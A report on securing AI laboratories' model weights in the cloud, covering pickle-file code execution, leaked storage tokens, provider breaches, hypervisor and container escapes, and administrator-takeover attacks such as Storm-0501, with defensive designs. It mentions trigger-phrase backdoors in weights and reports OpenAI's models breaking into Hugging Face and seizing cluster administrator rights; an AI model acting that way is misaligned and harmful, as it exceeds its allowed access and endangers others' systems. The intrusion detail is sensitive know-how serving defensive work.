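An attacker who can write to the storage, rather than only read from it, can change the laboratory's copy of a model and may be able to take over the machines that load it.

The files in Microsoft's repository used pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens a file. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have added malicious code to every model in the storage account. Researchers who followed Microsoft's instructions would then have run it on their own machines. Neither company reported any sign that this happened.

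Trend Micro, another security company, found a similar token in a public download link for PC Manager, Microsoft's maintenance program for Windows. The token let anyone who had it write and delete files, so an attacker might have been able to replace the installer.

The same weakness can let an intruder move from a laboratory's research environment into production. If both environments use one bucket, and the serving machines load the newest model from it at startup, an intruder in a research job can replace the model file with one that contains code. The next serving machine to start runs that code with access to customers' requests and anything else the serving role is allowed to use. The intruder needs no route to the serving network and no role in the serving account, and the malicious file passes through the firewall as a routine download.

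Formats such as safetensors store only numbers, so the file cannot carry hidden code. An intruder can still alter the numbers, for example to make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase. To detect this, the training job can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and record it where research programs cannot write. Serving machines then reject any file whose hash doesn't match the recorded one. The hash cannot reveal changes an intruder made before the training job saved the model.

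Test scripts, job settings and container images determine what production machines run, just as model files do, so research environments should not be able to write to the copies that production uses.

### A configuration file with a key to another account

Stored files can also contain credentials. Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated a break-in at a customer and named the operation SCARLETEEL. The intruder found a key to a second AWS account in a bucket.

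*SCARLETEEL* (Pellitteri, 2023) describes how an intruder entered through a flaw in an internet-facing program in a Kubernetes cluster. They started mining cryptocurrency, which may have been the original aim or a distraction, and took the temporary credentials of the machine's role.

The customer had meant to let this role read one bucket, but the role's permissions covered everything in the account. The intruder read more than a terabyte of data from buckets, stole proprietary software, and found more credentials that let them turn off some of the account's logs.

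One of the stored files was a state file from Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from written instructions. A state file lists what Terraform has built, and teams often put it in a bucket so that their automated systems can share it. State files are plain text and can include passwords and keys. This one contained a permanent key for a user in another AWS account.

The intruder tried the key, which gave access to the second account from the first, but the user it belonged to had very narrow permissions. Those permissions blocked every attempt to explore the second account except a harmless call that returns the caller's own identity.

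An AI laboratory's training account might fare worse, because the identity that builds a cluster usually needs broad rights. Someone with read-only access to a bucket can use the keys stored in it to control other systems. The laboratory should therefore keep each environment's state files in a bucket that only that environment's deployment system can read. The deployment system should also use a temporary role, so that there is no permanent key to store.

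Training data can also contain credentials. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face. One gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7 percent of the world's population. Laboratories collect text and code on a similar scale, so they should scan their own buckets for credentials, starting with the buckets that many people can read.

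### Three ways to pass on a checkpoint

The hypothetical laboratory on AWS has to move finished models from its training environment to its serving environment. It could let both environments use one bucket, give the serving environment read access to the bucket where training checkpoints are saved, or copy approved models into a separate release bucket.

| | One shared bucket | Cross-account read access | Reviewed copy |
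|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read | Training and serving can read everything | Training and serving can read the checkpoints | Training can read the checkpoints; serving can read only released models |
| Who can write | Training and serving | Training | Training writes checkpoints; only a release program writes released models |
| What a stolen serving credential exposes | Every checkpoint, which the thief can also alter | Every checkpoint the grant covers, to read only | Released models, to read only |
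| What happens to a checkpoint altered in training | Serving can load it at once | Serving can load it at once | It has to pass the review first |

The shared bucket is the easiest option to set up, but it is also the hardest to defend because anyone who breaks into either environment can alter what the other one loads. The laboratory is also likely to give more users access over time, since researchers want checkpoints too.

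With cross-account read access, the serving account cannot change files in the bucket. But if the grant covers the whole bucket, an attacker who breaks into a customer-facing machine can read unfinished, unreleased models. Limiting the grant to a folder of finished models helps, as long as nobody saves other files there.

A reviewed copy starts when an engineer asks to release a particular checkpoint. A release program compares the checkpoint's hash with the one the training job recorded, checks that the file contains only numbers, and runs the laboratory's usual tests on the model. After a second person approves, the program copies the file and checks the hash again, in case somebody replaced the file between the test and the copy.

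No reviewer can read a trillion weights, and a well-hidden change made during training could pass every test. The review mainly catches files that changed after training or came from the wrong run. It also delays urgent fixes and creates another full copy of the weights, although RAND advises laboratories to keep the number of copies to a minimum. The release program becomes a valuable target because it can read unreleased models and controls which models run in production.

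These drawbacks are worth accepting for models that serve customers. Both buckets can be in the weights account, so the design needs no new account. Direct read access is good enough for an internal test job that runs in a sandbox and needs one checkpoint for a few hours.

### Encryption keys in another account

The example laboratory keeps its encryption keys in the weights account, so one administrator there could open both the bucket and the key. A more cautious laboratory could put the keys in another account that different people run. A serving machine then needs permission from the bucket's owner to read a model and from the key's owner to decrypt it. This statement in the policy of the key for released models gives the second permission:

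```json
{
  "Sid": "LetServingDecryptReleases",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/ModelServer"
  },
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "kms:ViaService": "s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com"
    }
  }
}
```

`Resource` here means only the key that the policy is attached to, and the condition allows that key to be used only through AWS's storage service in one region. The serving role's own policy must also allow decryption, because the request crosses accounts.

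If an engineer makes the release bucket public by mistake, strangers still cannot read the models, because they have no permission to use the key. Similarly, if checkpoints have a different key, the serving role cannot read them even if someone carelessly grants it access to their bucket. These keys do not stop a thief who controls a serving machine, because that machine is allowed to use both the release bucket and its key. They also do not stop someone with a leaked signed link, AWS's counterpart to Azure's tokens, if the identity that created the link can decrypt the file.

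On Azure and Google Cloud, a separate key gives less protection. The customer normally lets the storage service use the key, and the service then decrypts files for anyone whose request it accepts. A customer-controlled key in another Azure subscription would not have kept out anyone who had the link from GitHub. The key's owner could have disabled it in an emergency, but that would have blocked every reader, including legitimate ones.

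To stop someone with a stolen token from reading the files, a laboratory on those clouds has to encrypt them before uploading them, as OpenAI does on Azure. The laboratory then has to deliver the key safely to each program that needs it.

Whoever runs the key account can also make every model unreadable by deleting the key. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key, so the laboratory has time to cancel the deletion if somebody is watching for such requests.

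### Defaults against public access

New storage buckets on the three large clouds are private by default. Since April 2023, AWS has also blocked public access to new buckets by default, so an engineer has to remove the block before making one public. Google Cloud's organization policy against public buckets serves the same purpose.

Azure used to let customers open a container to anonymous readers without first changing a setting on the storage account. *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (Chakraborti, 2023) announced that new accounts would block both anonymous access and automatic copying to another tenant by default. Microsoft did not change existing accounts, so a laboratory has to check its older ones itself.

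Exposures continue despite these defaults. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files exposed in a storage bucket belonging to the AI company 302.ai. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody has confirmed that criminals took them.

The new Azure default would not have prevented Microsoft's own leak. The researchers' storage account was already private, and a request with a valid token does not count as anonymous.

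## When isolation between a provider's customers fails

Accounts, roles and virtual networks protect a laboratory only if its provider keeps customers apart and keeps intruders out of its own systems. In October 2026, Fireworks AI lost customer data after an intruder broke into a cloud provider it rented machines from. Fireworks runs open models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train models.

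### Fireworks' machines in another company's cloud

Fireworks rented machines from a provider for research and development. An intruder attacked the provider on October 23, according to Fireworks' bulletin of November 9, quoted by Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The next day, the intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through the provider and ran a workload there that exposed more customer data.

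Published accounts of the bulletin do not name the provider or explain how a break-in there gave access to Fireworks' machines. The intruder may have exploited a weakness in the separation between customers or used the provider's own administrative tools. Either way, the attack came through systems Fireworks did not control.

Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person who put the loss at tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. In a case like this, the damage depends on what the machines hold and what their roles can read, both of which the customer controls.

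*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected the intrusion on October 24 and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25. The company replaced credentials, removed excess permissions and tightened its network routes. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and moved some training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection.

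### The stolen credentials found on October 6

Fireworks had discovered a separate breach on October 6, in which an outsider used the company's internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Fireworks at first reported only that the intruder had reached evaluation job settings in which customers had stored keys and tokens. Its investigators later found that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited number of customers, datasets and incomplete model weights.

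Fireworks linked this breach to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models. The company has not explained how the group got the credentials and did not say who was behind the attack through the cloud provider.

Three customers traced their own incidents to Fireworks. Uber had built a separate cloud environment for its vendor, and on October 7 an intruder used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's license data there without triggering Uber's alerts. The separation may have kept the intruder out of Uber's other systems, but it could not protect the data Uber had put in that environment.

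The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a bucket of records from its coding agent. Working credentials in those records led to someone planting a tampered software extension, which Cursor distributed for about 11 hours on October 29. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the productivity company Notion lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of its customers' workspaces. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

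### Hosting platforms that run customers' code

An AI hosting platform runs many customers' models on shared machines. In 2024 Wiz, the company that found Microsoft's exposed storage token, published tests of three such platforms: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. All three let customers run code as part of the normal service, and Wiz used this to test what else its code could reach.

On Hugging Face, Wiz used a malicious model to get into a shared Kubernetes cluster and found a way to gain further rights there, which could have exposed other customers' models. Wiz could also overwrite other customers' container images in a shared registry. On Replicate, it reached a queue that carried customers' prompts and results, and could have read or altered them. On SAP AI Core, it started from an ordinary training job and gained access to customers' files, then administrator rights over the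 cluster and credentials for customers' accounts on other clouds.

None of the three companies reported misuse. Replicate learned of its flaw in January 2024 and fixed it before Wiz published the details in May. SAP's fix took nearly four months, partly because Wiz found ways around the first version.

A customer's own accounts and networks could not have protected a model on these platforms, because the customer had already copied it outside them, so a laboratory should keep unreleased weights off shared hosting platforms. Separate accounts and networks could have limited what an attacker did with the credentials taken from SAP.

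Hugging Face had a related problem two years later, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a study by the research company SemiAnalysis, reports that the models attacked a service that processes uploaded datasets and took credentials from the machine running it. They then gained administrator rights in several Kubernetes clusters. One cluster had no rule to reject containers configured for privileged access to the machine. OpenAI's 2024 design used an admission controller for this kind of check. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

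Customers' data can also mix without an attacker. In September 2025, Google found that its Vertex AI service had sent a limited number of responses from third-party models to the wrong recipients. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* attributes this to a technical issue that did not affect Google's own models and has since been resolved.

### Containers on accelerator machines

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a machine's GPUs, has to run partly with administrator rights. A flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266, let a specially made container image run code with those rights outside the container. On a machine shared by several customers, an attacker could then have read or changed other customers' models and data.

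Wiz demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit in July. There were no public reports of misuse. But each provider had to install the new version, and Nanos and colleagues still found vulnerable machines at several providers in 2026.

The researchers' test code escaped from its container and took over the virtual machine underneath. They did not try to go further. To reach another customer, an attacker would also have had to break out of the virtual machine. If the machine had run different customers' containers side by side, virtual networks would not have protected those customers, because the attack never crossed a network.

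A laboratory that rents whole machines and installs its own software has to update the toolkit itself. Renting whole machines means the flaw no longer exposes the laboratory to other customers, but an untrusted research job could still take over a machine and read the weights another job has loaded there.

### Virtual machines

Virtual machines are a stronger barrier than containers. The physical computer they run on, called the host, runs a program called a hypervisor that decides which parts of the host's memory each virtual machine may use. Researchers found several ways past this barrier in 2026.

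One flaw was in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Researchers used it to read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory from a virtual machine they had rented at DigitalOcean. On a shared server, host memory can include other customers' data. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) explains that under certain conditions the processor kept using a memory table that the host had already discarded. The virtual machine could fill that space with its own entries and use them to reach memory that should have been off limits. A 2022 security fix had introduced the flaw.

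The researchers also changed the host's memory, but only on their own server. The flaw affects hosts with AMD processors that allow nested virtualization, which lets customers run virtual machines inside their virtual machines. Many providers had not turned this feature on for AMD machines, so they were not vulnerable. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) describes another flaw that requires nested virtualization, on hosts with ARM processors.

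Laboratories may need nested virtualization to sandbox untrusted code. OpenAI now requires sandboxes based on virtual machines for such code, and running them inside a rented virtual machine usually depends on nested virtualization. On bare metal, the laboratory runs the hypervisor itself and shares the machine with no other customers, but it has to fix hypervisor flaws before one of its own jobs or AI agents exploits them.

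The third flaw, PwnEscape, was in Linux's networking code. A researcher showed that code in a sandbox at the cloud company Vercel could read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each packet it sent. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), the researcher also took full control of a host, but only in a laboratory copy of Vercel's setup. No one is known to have misused the flaw.

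*PwnEscape* suggests that customers should expect more of these discoveries. Yibelo reports that the team used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reasoning and found the underlying weakness within three days. Vercel's sandbox was well secured, and the team found no configuration mistakes in it. An attacker with similar tools could look for the next flaw in secret.

### The identity service

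Entra ID checks who may use Azure's control plane, so a flaw there can defeat every boundary a customer has built with permissions. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that an attacker could use a token from their own tenant to act as almost any user in another customer's tenant. Those users included top-level administrators, who can give themselves control over the tenant's Azure subscriptions and the storage in them.

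Microsoft's services used these tokens among themselves to act on behalf of users. The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, was that an old interface to the directory did not properly check which tenant a token came from. The tokens also bypassed customers' sign-in rules, including requirements for multi-factor authentication.

Microsoft found no misuse in its own records. Customers could not confirm this, because an attacker could have read a customer's directory without leaving an entry in the customer's logs. Changes would have left entries, but these would have looked like the work of the customer's own administrators.

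Moving the weights to another Azure subscription or tenant would not have helped, because the flaw affected tenants generally. Network rules would have given little protection against an attacker who could change them. The best defense was one outside Microsoft's control, such as encrypting the weights before upload and storing the key elsewhere. The 2023 attack in which hackers used a Microsoft signing key showed the same dependence on one identity service.

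| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Would separate accounts and networks have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP AI Core | January 25, 2024 | May 15, 2024 | Only to limit the use of credentials stored on the platform |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | May 17, 2025 | July 15, 2025 | Not on a machine shared with other customers |
| Entra ID | July 14, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | Hardly, because an attacker could act as their administrator |
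| KVM on AMD hosts | October 21, 2026 | Merged into Linux on November 2 and released on November 17 | No, because the attack goes through the host's memory |

Microsoft could protect all its customers within three days because it runs Entra ID itself. The fixes for KVM and the NVIDIA toolkit only help once each operator has installed them. But a flaw in a central service exposes nearly everyone until the fix arrives, while customers of a single careless provider can leave.

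### What a customer can buy or demand

| Measure | What it protects against | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machines | Attacks from other customers on the same machine | The provider's staff, control plane, storage and shared networks |
| Network control on separate hardware | A tenant with full control of a machine changing the network rules around it | The hardware's firmware and how the provider has set it up |
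| Confidential computing | Host software and administrators reading memory | The chip makers and the laboratory's own software |
| Contract terms | Unapproved access, late warnings and slow fixes, if the provider complies | The provider's honesty and records |

### Dedicated machines

AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all offer physical servers that no other customer shares, which RAND recommends from level 3 upward. The large virtual machines used for training usually occupy a whole server anyway, but a laboratory that needs this guaranteed should pay for a dedicated server. A dedicated server would have kept other customers' virtual machines from using the KVM flaw or PwnEscape to read its memory.

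Isolation between customers doesn't protect a machine if an intruder has a key to it. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorized activity over 16 days at Brev, an NVIDIA service for renting GPU machines. The intruder may have obtained keys to customers' virtual machines, though the investigation found no evidence of misuse. At another provider, Nanos and colleagues found that a single provider key gave administrator access to every machine in the cluster.

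A laboratory should ask which provider keys and programs remain on a machine after handover. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier laboratories rent bare metal and generally limit the operator to read-only access. The operator can watch for hardware faults but should not be able to log in and copy a checkpoint.

### Separate hardware for network control

Customers control the operating system on a bare-metal machine, so providers enforce network rules outside it. AWS uses its Nitro cards, and many smaller providers use NVIDIA's BlueField, a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system.

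This works only if the customer cannot get into the card. By default, BlueField trusts the machine's administrator, who in a bare-metal cloud is often the customer. Nanos and colleagues found at least one rented machine where they could see the private link to the card. A customer might be able to use such a link to change the rules that isolate it from other customers.

The next customer is also at risk. The card stores its own software, so any tampering with it remains after the provider erases and reinstalls the main machine. A laboratory renting bare metal should ask the provider to use BlueField's "zero-trust" mode, which closes the machine's link to the card, and to reinstall the card's software between customers. The laboratory can check whether the link is closed, but it has to trust the provider to reinstall the software.

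The fast training network needs separate protection. A machine left in InfiniBand's default partition may be able to see every other machine on the network. In one cluster, Nanos and colleagues found the names of 532 machines and other endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers. In another, their four machines could not reach one another over InfiniBand but could detect 80 machines on the network. A laboratory should check what its machines can detect over InfiniBand before it puts any weights on a new cluster.

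### Confidential computing on accelerators

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and keeps the host from reading it. NVIDIA's accelerators have supported a similar mode since the H100, when used with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. This can protect weights while a program uses them, whereas ordinary storage encryption protects them only until the program loads the file.

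The laboratory also needs proof that the machine is a genuine protected one, which it gets through a process called attestation. When the machine starts, the processor records which software it has loaded and signs a report using a key that the chip maker vouches for. The accelerator produces its own report. The laboratory's key service checks both reports and releases the key to the weights only if the hardware and software match what the laboratory expects.

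Attestation fails if someone can forge the report. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on SEV-SNP, AMD's version of confidential computing. Both let a hostile host read data from protected virtual machines, and Mior also lets it change their memory and forge attestation reports. A dishonest provider might use a forged report to trick a laboratory into sending the key to a machine the provider can read.

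Confidential computing also doesn't protect against flaws in the customer's own programs. In November 2026, an intruder broke into NEAR AI, which runs models in confidential mode, through SGLang, the open-source software that served its models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder could have watched requests on one server as it processed them, including confidential ones. This was possible even though the encryption had not failed, because the intruder's code was running inside the protected environment.

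This mode suits serving models better than frontier training. The first confidential GPU machines on Azure and Google Cloud each had a single H100, while a training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Data moving between an H100 and the main processor must also pass through an encrypted staging area, which slows jobs that move a lot of data. Newer accelerators extend the protection to links between chips.

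Confidential computing is still worth having for a serving cluster. Mior and Skyfall require control of the host, so a technician with ordinary access or another customer who has broken out of a virtual machine would have much more work to do. But confidential computing does not justify placing weights with a provider the laboratory would otherwise distrust.

### Contract terms on access and warning

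Azure's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval let customers approve or refuse many requests by support staff to see their data. Both have exceptions, including for emergencies and legal demands. AWS has put its no-login rule for Nitro machines into its service terms. These commitments restrain ordinary employees, but the provider runs the systems that enforce them. This is why the dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners was hard to settle.

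A contract should also set a deadline for warning customers about a breach. Fireworks warned Uber within three days of finding the October 6 breach, and Uber then cut its connections. Notion got its first notice on November 2, nine days after the attack through the cloud provider and 27 days after Fireworks found the stolen credentials. Four days later, Notion learned that intruders might have accessed its customers' data. A laboratory that gives a provider a key to its storage should be able to revoke the key within minutes, and should want to hear of a suspected breach before the provider finishes investigating.

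The same terms need to cover the provider's own suppliers. Fireworks' customers had contracts with Fireworks, but one of the intrusions began at a company that many of them may not have known about. A laboratory can ask for a list of those suppliers, advance notice of changes and a ban on moving its data to development machines.

Other useful contract terms include deadlines for installing security fixes and permission to test the separation between customers. The laboratory should run these tests, because a fine would not undo a theft of weights.

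### Large clouds and smaller accelerator clouds

The large clouds publish more evidence about their security than neoclouds, the smaller clouds that mainly rent out accelerators. AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle publish rules that set out what researchers may test and protect them from legal action. Azure and Google Cloud also pay researchers six-figure sums for the most serious flaws. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, with a paid program, and the others offered at most a contact address.

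The best comparative evidence on neoclouds comes from Nanos and colleagues, who tested 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. They found management networks open to customers, storage that did not properly check permissions, and customers separated only by containers. They looked only for known flaws and configuration errors, so a skilled attacker might have found more.

In one case, the provider ran several customers on a shared Kubernetes cluster with software more than two years out of date. The researchers showed they could run code in another customer's environment, using a second account the provider had set up for them. Another customer on the cluster served AI models to the public, so an attacker might have been able to read its users' prompts and alter the answers. The provider took a few months to fix the problem.

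Another provider gave each customer a monitoring page that showed only that customer's machines, but the page used a key that could read the records of every customer, including banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The records did not contain weights, but the leak would still matter to a laboratory worried about algorithmic insights, because they included project names and GPU usage, from which a competitor could learn when a large run started.

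The large clouds were not consistently up to date either. Azure passed four checks that a low-rated provider failed, but its NVIDIA driver was older than the recommended minimum in both environments tested. The results are limited as a comparison because SemiAnalysis sells research on these companies and tested clusters that the providers supplied. All the providers either confirmed fixes or had them verified within 90 days.

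The number of published flaws in a provider's systems can reflect how much scrutiny the provider gets. Even so, a laboratory has less information about most neoclouds and has to do more checking itself. It can rent a whole bare-metal cluster, install its own software, and test the network and management links before use. It can also keep its long-term copies of weights elsewhere and give the cluster short-lived access to only the checkpoints it needs.

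## Storm-0501 and the protection of top-level administrators

An intruder who takes over a customer's top-level administrator account can cross the customer's boundaries without finding a flaw in the provider's systems. A criminal group called Storm-0501 did this to a large company. Microsoft's *Storm-0501’s evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes how the group took control of the company's Azure subscriptions, copied its data, deleted much of the original and demanded a ransom.

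### From the office network to every subscription

The company had several subsidiaries with separate Azure tenants. Each subsidiary also ran its own Active Directory domain, which manages logins on an office network. These domains trusted one another, and servers copied users and password changes from them to the tenants. The tenants were therefore connected through the office networks, even though they were separate in the cloud.

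Storm-0501 had gained administrator rights in one domain when it tried to sign in to the first tenant as several privileged users. It probably had their passwords, but the tenant's sign-in rules and MFA requirement stopped it. The group then moved through the office networks to another domain, which was connected to a second tenant.

There Storm-0501 found an account with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra ID. The account did not belong to a person, and nobody had registered a second factor for it. The group reset the password in the office directory, and a server copied the new password to the cloud. When the group signed in, Entra ID prompted it to register a second factor. It registered one of its own, which let it pass the MFA check.

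The company also accepted sign-ins to Azure's web portal only from machines registered in both the office directory and Entra ID. The group tried and failed to sign in from several company machines before it found a server that met this requirement. The rule slowed the group down but could not keep it out, because the group could move freely between the company's machines.

A Global Administrator does not automatically have access to the data in Azure subscriptions but can get it with a single control-plane call. *Your Microsoft Cloud Is the Attackers Computer* (Metcalf, 2025) describes this as one-click control of all subscriptions and cites a 2020 account of the method. The call let Storm-0501 assign roles in every subscription, and it made itself the Owner of them all. After that, the company's division of its data among subscriptions no longer limited what Storm-0501 could reach.

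Network restrictions didn't stop the group either, because it turned on public access to the storage accounts that were closed to the internet. It also took the account keys wherever the company had left them enabled, then copied the data to its own systems. The copies would have been useless to the group if the company had encrypted the data before uploading it and kept the encryption key outside Azure.

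### Which deletion protections held

The group then deleted storage accounts, disk snapshots and backups so that the company could not restore its data. Several protections got in the way, with different results:

| Protection | What it does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Resource lock | Blocks deletion or changes, even by an Owner | The group removed several locks and continued deleting |
| Immutability policy | Stops anyone from overwriting or deleting stored files | The group removed some policies, but others held |
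| Soft delete for encryption keys | Keeps a deleted key recoverable, by default for 90 days | The company could recover the key the group deleted |

An Owner can remove a resource lock, so locks mainly prevent accidents. Immutability policies are stronger if the customer locks them, because nobody can delete a locked policy or shorten its term. Microsoft does not explain why some policies withstood the attack, but most likely the victim had locked them.

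When Storm-0501 could not delete files, it encrypted them with a new key and then deleted the key. The attempt failed because soft delete kept the key recoverable. Microsoft also recommends purge protection, which stops an administrator from permanently deleting a key before the recovery period ends. A laboratory that encrypts its weights with its own key should turn on purge protection.

Locked immutability policies can also protect checkpoints, but a laboratory has to choose which checkpoints to lock. If a training run saves a 2-terabyte checkpoint every ten minutes, keeping them all for 30 days takes 8,640 terabytes. Keeping one a day takes 60 terabytes and limits the loss to about a day of training.

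None of these protections would have prevented the copying. For an AI laboratory, copying is a more serious harm than deletion, because the laboratory can retrain a deleted model but has no way to make a thief give up a copy.

### The same weakness on AWS and Google Cloud

| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level administrator | Global Administrator | Administrators and root user of the management account | Super administrator |
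| Usual way into the environments below | Take control of all subscriptions with one call | Use the default administrator role in each member account | Grant a user the Organization Administrator role |
| Larger boundary that can contain the damage | A separate tenant with no shared directory | A second organization | A second organization with its own identity account |

When an AWS organization creates an account, AWS adds a role called `OrganizationAccountAccessRole` to it. According to AWS, the role has full administrative permissions, and any identity in the management account can assume it if it has permission to do so. A full administrator there can grant that permission, and so could enter the example laboratory's weights account within seconds. AWS (2025) explains that an account that joins an organization by invitation does not have the role unless somebody creates it.

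The management account's root user is also hard to contain, because SCPs do not apply to it and the laboratory cannot remove it. Anyone who controls the account's registered email address and phone number may be able to recover the root login, so those need protection too.

The management account can also remove a member account from the organization. AWS's *CIRT insights*, from its incident response team, reports that intruders who gained control of a member account have removed it from the victim's organization from within. The victim's guardrails, central activity records and billing alerts then stopped covering the account, though it still held the victim's resources.

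Organizations created in the AWS web console after July 10, 2026 have a default service control policy (SCP) that prevents member accounts from leaving, but customers with older organizations have to add it themselves. The policy does not prevent the management account from removing a member.

On Google Cloud, the top-level administrator is the super administrator of Google Workspace (office software) or Cloud Identity (which only manages logins). Google's *Super administrator account best practices* explains that a super administrator can make another user an Organization Administrator, who manages the cloud resources. Google recommends keeping the two roles separate and not using super administrator accounts for daily cloud work.

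If a laboratory uses Google Workspace for its email, the people who manage employees' mailboxes may be super administrators, who could take control of the training projects and gain access to the model weights. A second Google Cloud organization with its own identity account would prevent this, provided different people run it.

### Administrator rights in eight minutes

Storm-0501 had to move through two office networks before it reached the cloud. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder on AWS who needed only eight minutes to get from a stolen credential to administrator rights. Brucato and Clark work for Sysdig, the company that investigated SCARLETEEL.

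On November 28, 2025, the intruder used credentials found in public storage buckets that held data for AI models. The credentials were not an administrator's, but they let the intruder change the code of an existing automated program that ran with administrator rights. The intruder used this program to create new credentials for an administrator.

The account belonged to an organization, and the intruder tried to move into the organization's other accounts. The intruder tried to use the default administrator role in the management account, but this failed because that role exists only in member accounts. The intruder also tried three account numbers from outside the organization. Two were digits in ascending and descending order, and the third may have been a stranger's real account. Brucato and Clark list no successful entry into another account.

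The account boundary therefore seems to have held. It would have given much less protection if the intruder had started in the management account.

The intruder used 19 identities in the first account, made up of five users and 14 sessions under six roles, so canceling the original credential would not have removed the intruder. A script found in the victim's storage would also have started a GPU machine with a public login page, giving the intruder a way back in without AWS credentials.

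Brucato and Clark infer that the intruder used a language model. They cite the speed of the attack, the style of the code, the invented account numbers and a reference to a code repository that does not exist. This evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. The timing matters to a defender whether or not the intruder used AI.

If an attacker took eight minutes to gain access and 27 to copy a 2-terabyte model at 10 gigabits per second, the theft would take 35 minutes. An engineer woken by an alert could easily need that long to find a laptop and start reading logs. AI models have improved since November 2025, so a laboratory should not assume that an attacker would still need eight minutes to gain access.

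Defenses that depend on a human response can still work if they block the dangerous action until someone approves it. With two-person approval, a change does not take effect until a colleague agrees, so a slow response causes delay but no loss. When an alert arrives after the change has taken effect, a slow response gives the intruder more time.

When a response cannot wait for approval, the laboratory can automate it, for example by suspending any identity that creates a new administrator outside the approved process or tries to take an account out of the organization. It should be more careful about automatically suspending the roles that training machines use, because a false alarm could interrupt an expensive run. Limits set in advance, such as bandwidth caps and rules on where data can go, suit those roles better.

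### Protecting the management account

The first step in a safer AWS design is to create the organization from a new account. An account that a company has used for years may contain old programs, users and keys, which would all become part of the management account.

The management account should not be used for ordinary work. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* advises limiting access to people who need to change the organization, and reviewing every month or quarter who has access to the account's password, MFA devices, email address and phone number.

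Next, the laboratory should restrict or delete the default administrator role in its most sensitive accounts. In the weights account, for example, it can edit the role so that only one named role from the management account can assume it. Deleting the role would not shut out a full administrator, who could regain entry through IAM Identity Center. These changes help mainly against a user with fewer privileges or a forgotten program in the management account.

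### Removing root logins from member accounts

Root users of member accounts are easier to protect. AWS lets customers delete these users' passwords, keys and MFA devices from one place and block password recovery. New accounts created in an organization have no root credentials by default.

A few repairs used to require a root login, such as deleting a bucket policy that blocks everyone, including the account's administrators. An authorized administrator can now start a root session limited to one such task. The session lasts at most 15 minutes, and SCPs still apply to it.

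Even this limited power needs care in the weights account, because deleting the bucket's policy removes the permission that lets the training account save checkpoints, along with any network restrictions in the policy. The laboratory should specify who may start these sessions and for which tasks, and have a corrected policy ready to apply immediately.

### Splitting the remaining root login

The management account must keep its root user. AWS requires MFA for this login and allows up to eight MFA devices. It suggests giving one group the password and another the devices, so that signing in requires a member of each. Recovery should be divided the same way, with one group controlling the registered email address and another the phone number. Otherwise, one person could reset both the password and the MFA.

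Hardware keys are the best choice for the MFA devices. A key works only with the genuine sign-in site, so a convincing fake page cannot collect anything that would work on the real site. The password should not be stored in a password manager that runs in the same AWS organization, because an outage could make it unavailable when administrators need it.

### Delegation and approval

AWS recommends moving administrative work out of the management account and into delegated administrator accounts, which guardrails do cover. For instance, a security account can manage root sessions. But an intruder in that account could start root sessions in the weights account, and an intruder in an account that manages staff sign-in could give themselves access to the weights. The laboratory should have few such accounts and protect them nearly as well as the management account.

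A second person should approve any change to the guardrails. AWS has a multi-party approval service, but it does not cover these changes. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only operations in the backup and payment cryptography services.

The laboratory can instead keep its policies as code, as AWS recommends, and require another person to approve each change before a deployment program applies it. Everyday administrators would have no permission to edit the policies directly. The deployment program then has the power of a top-level administrator, as does anyone who can turn off the review in the code repository, so both need the same two-person rule.

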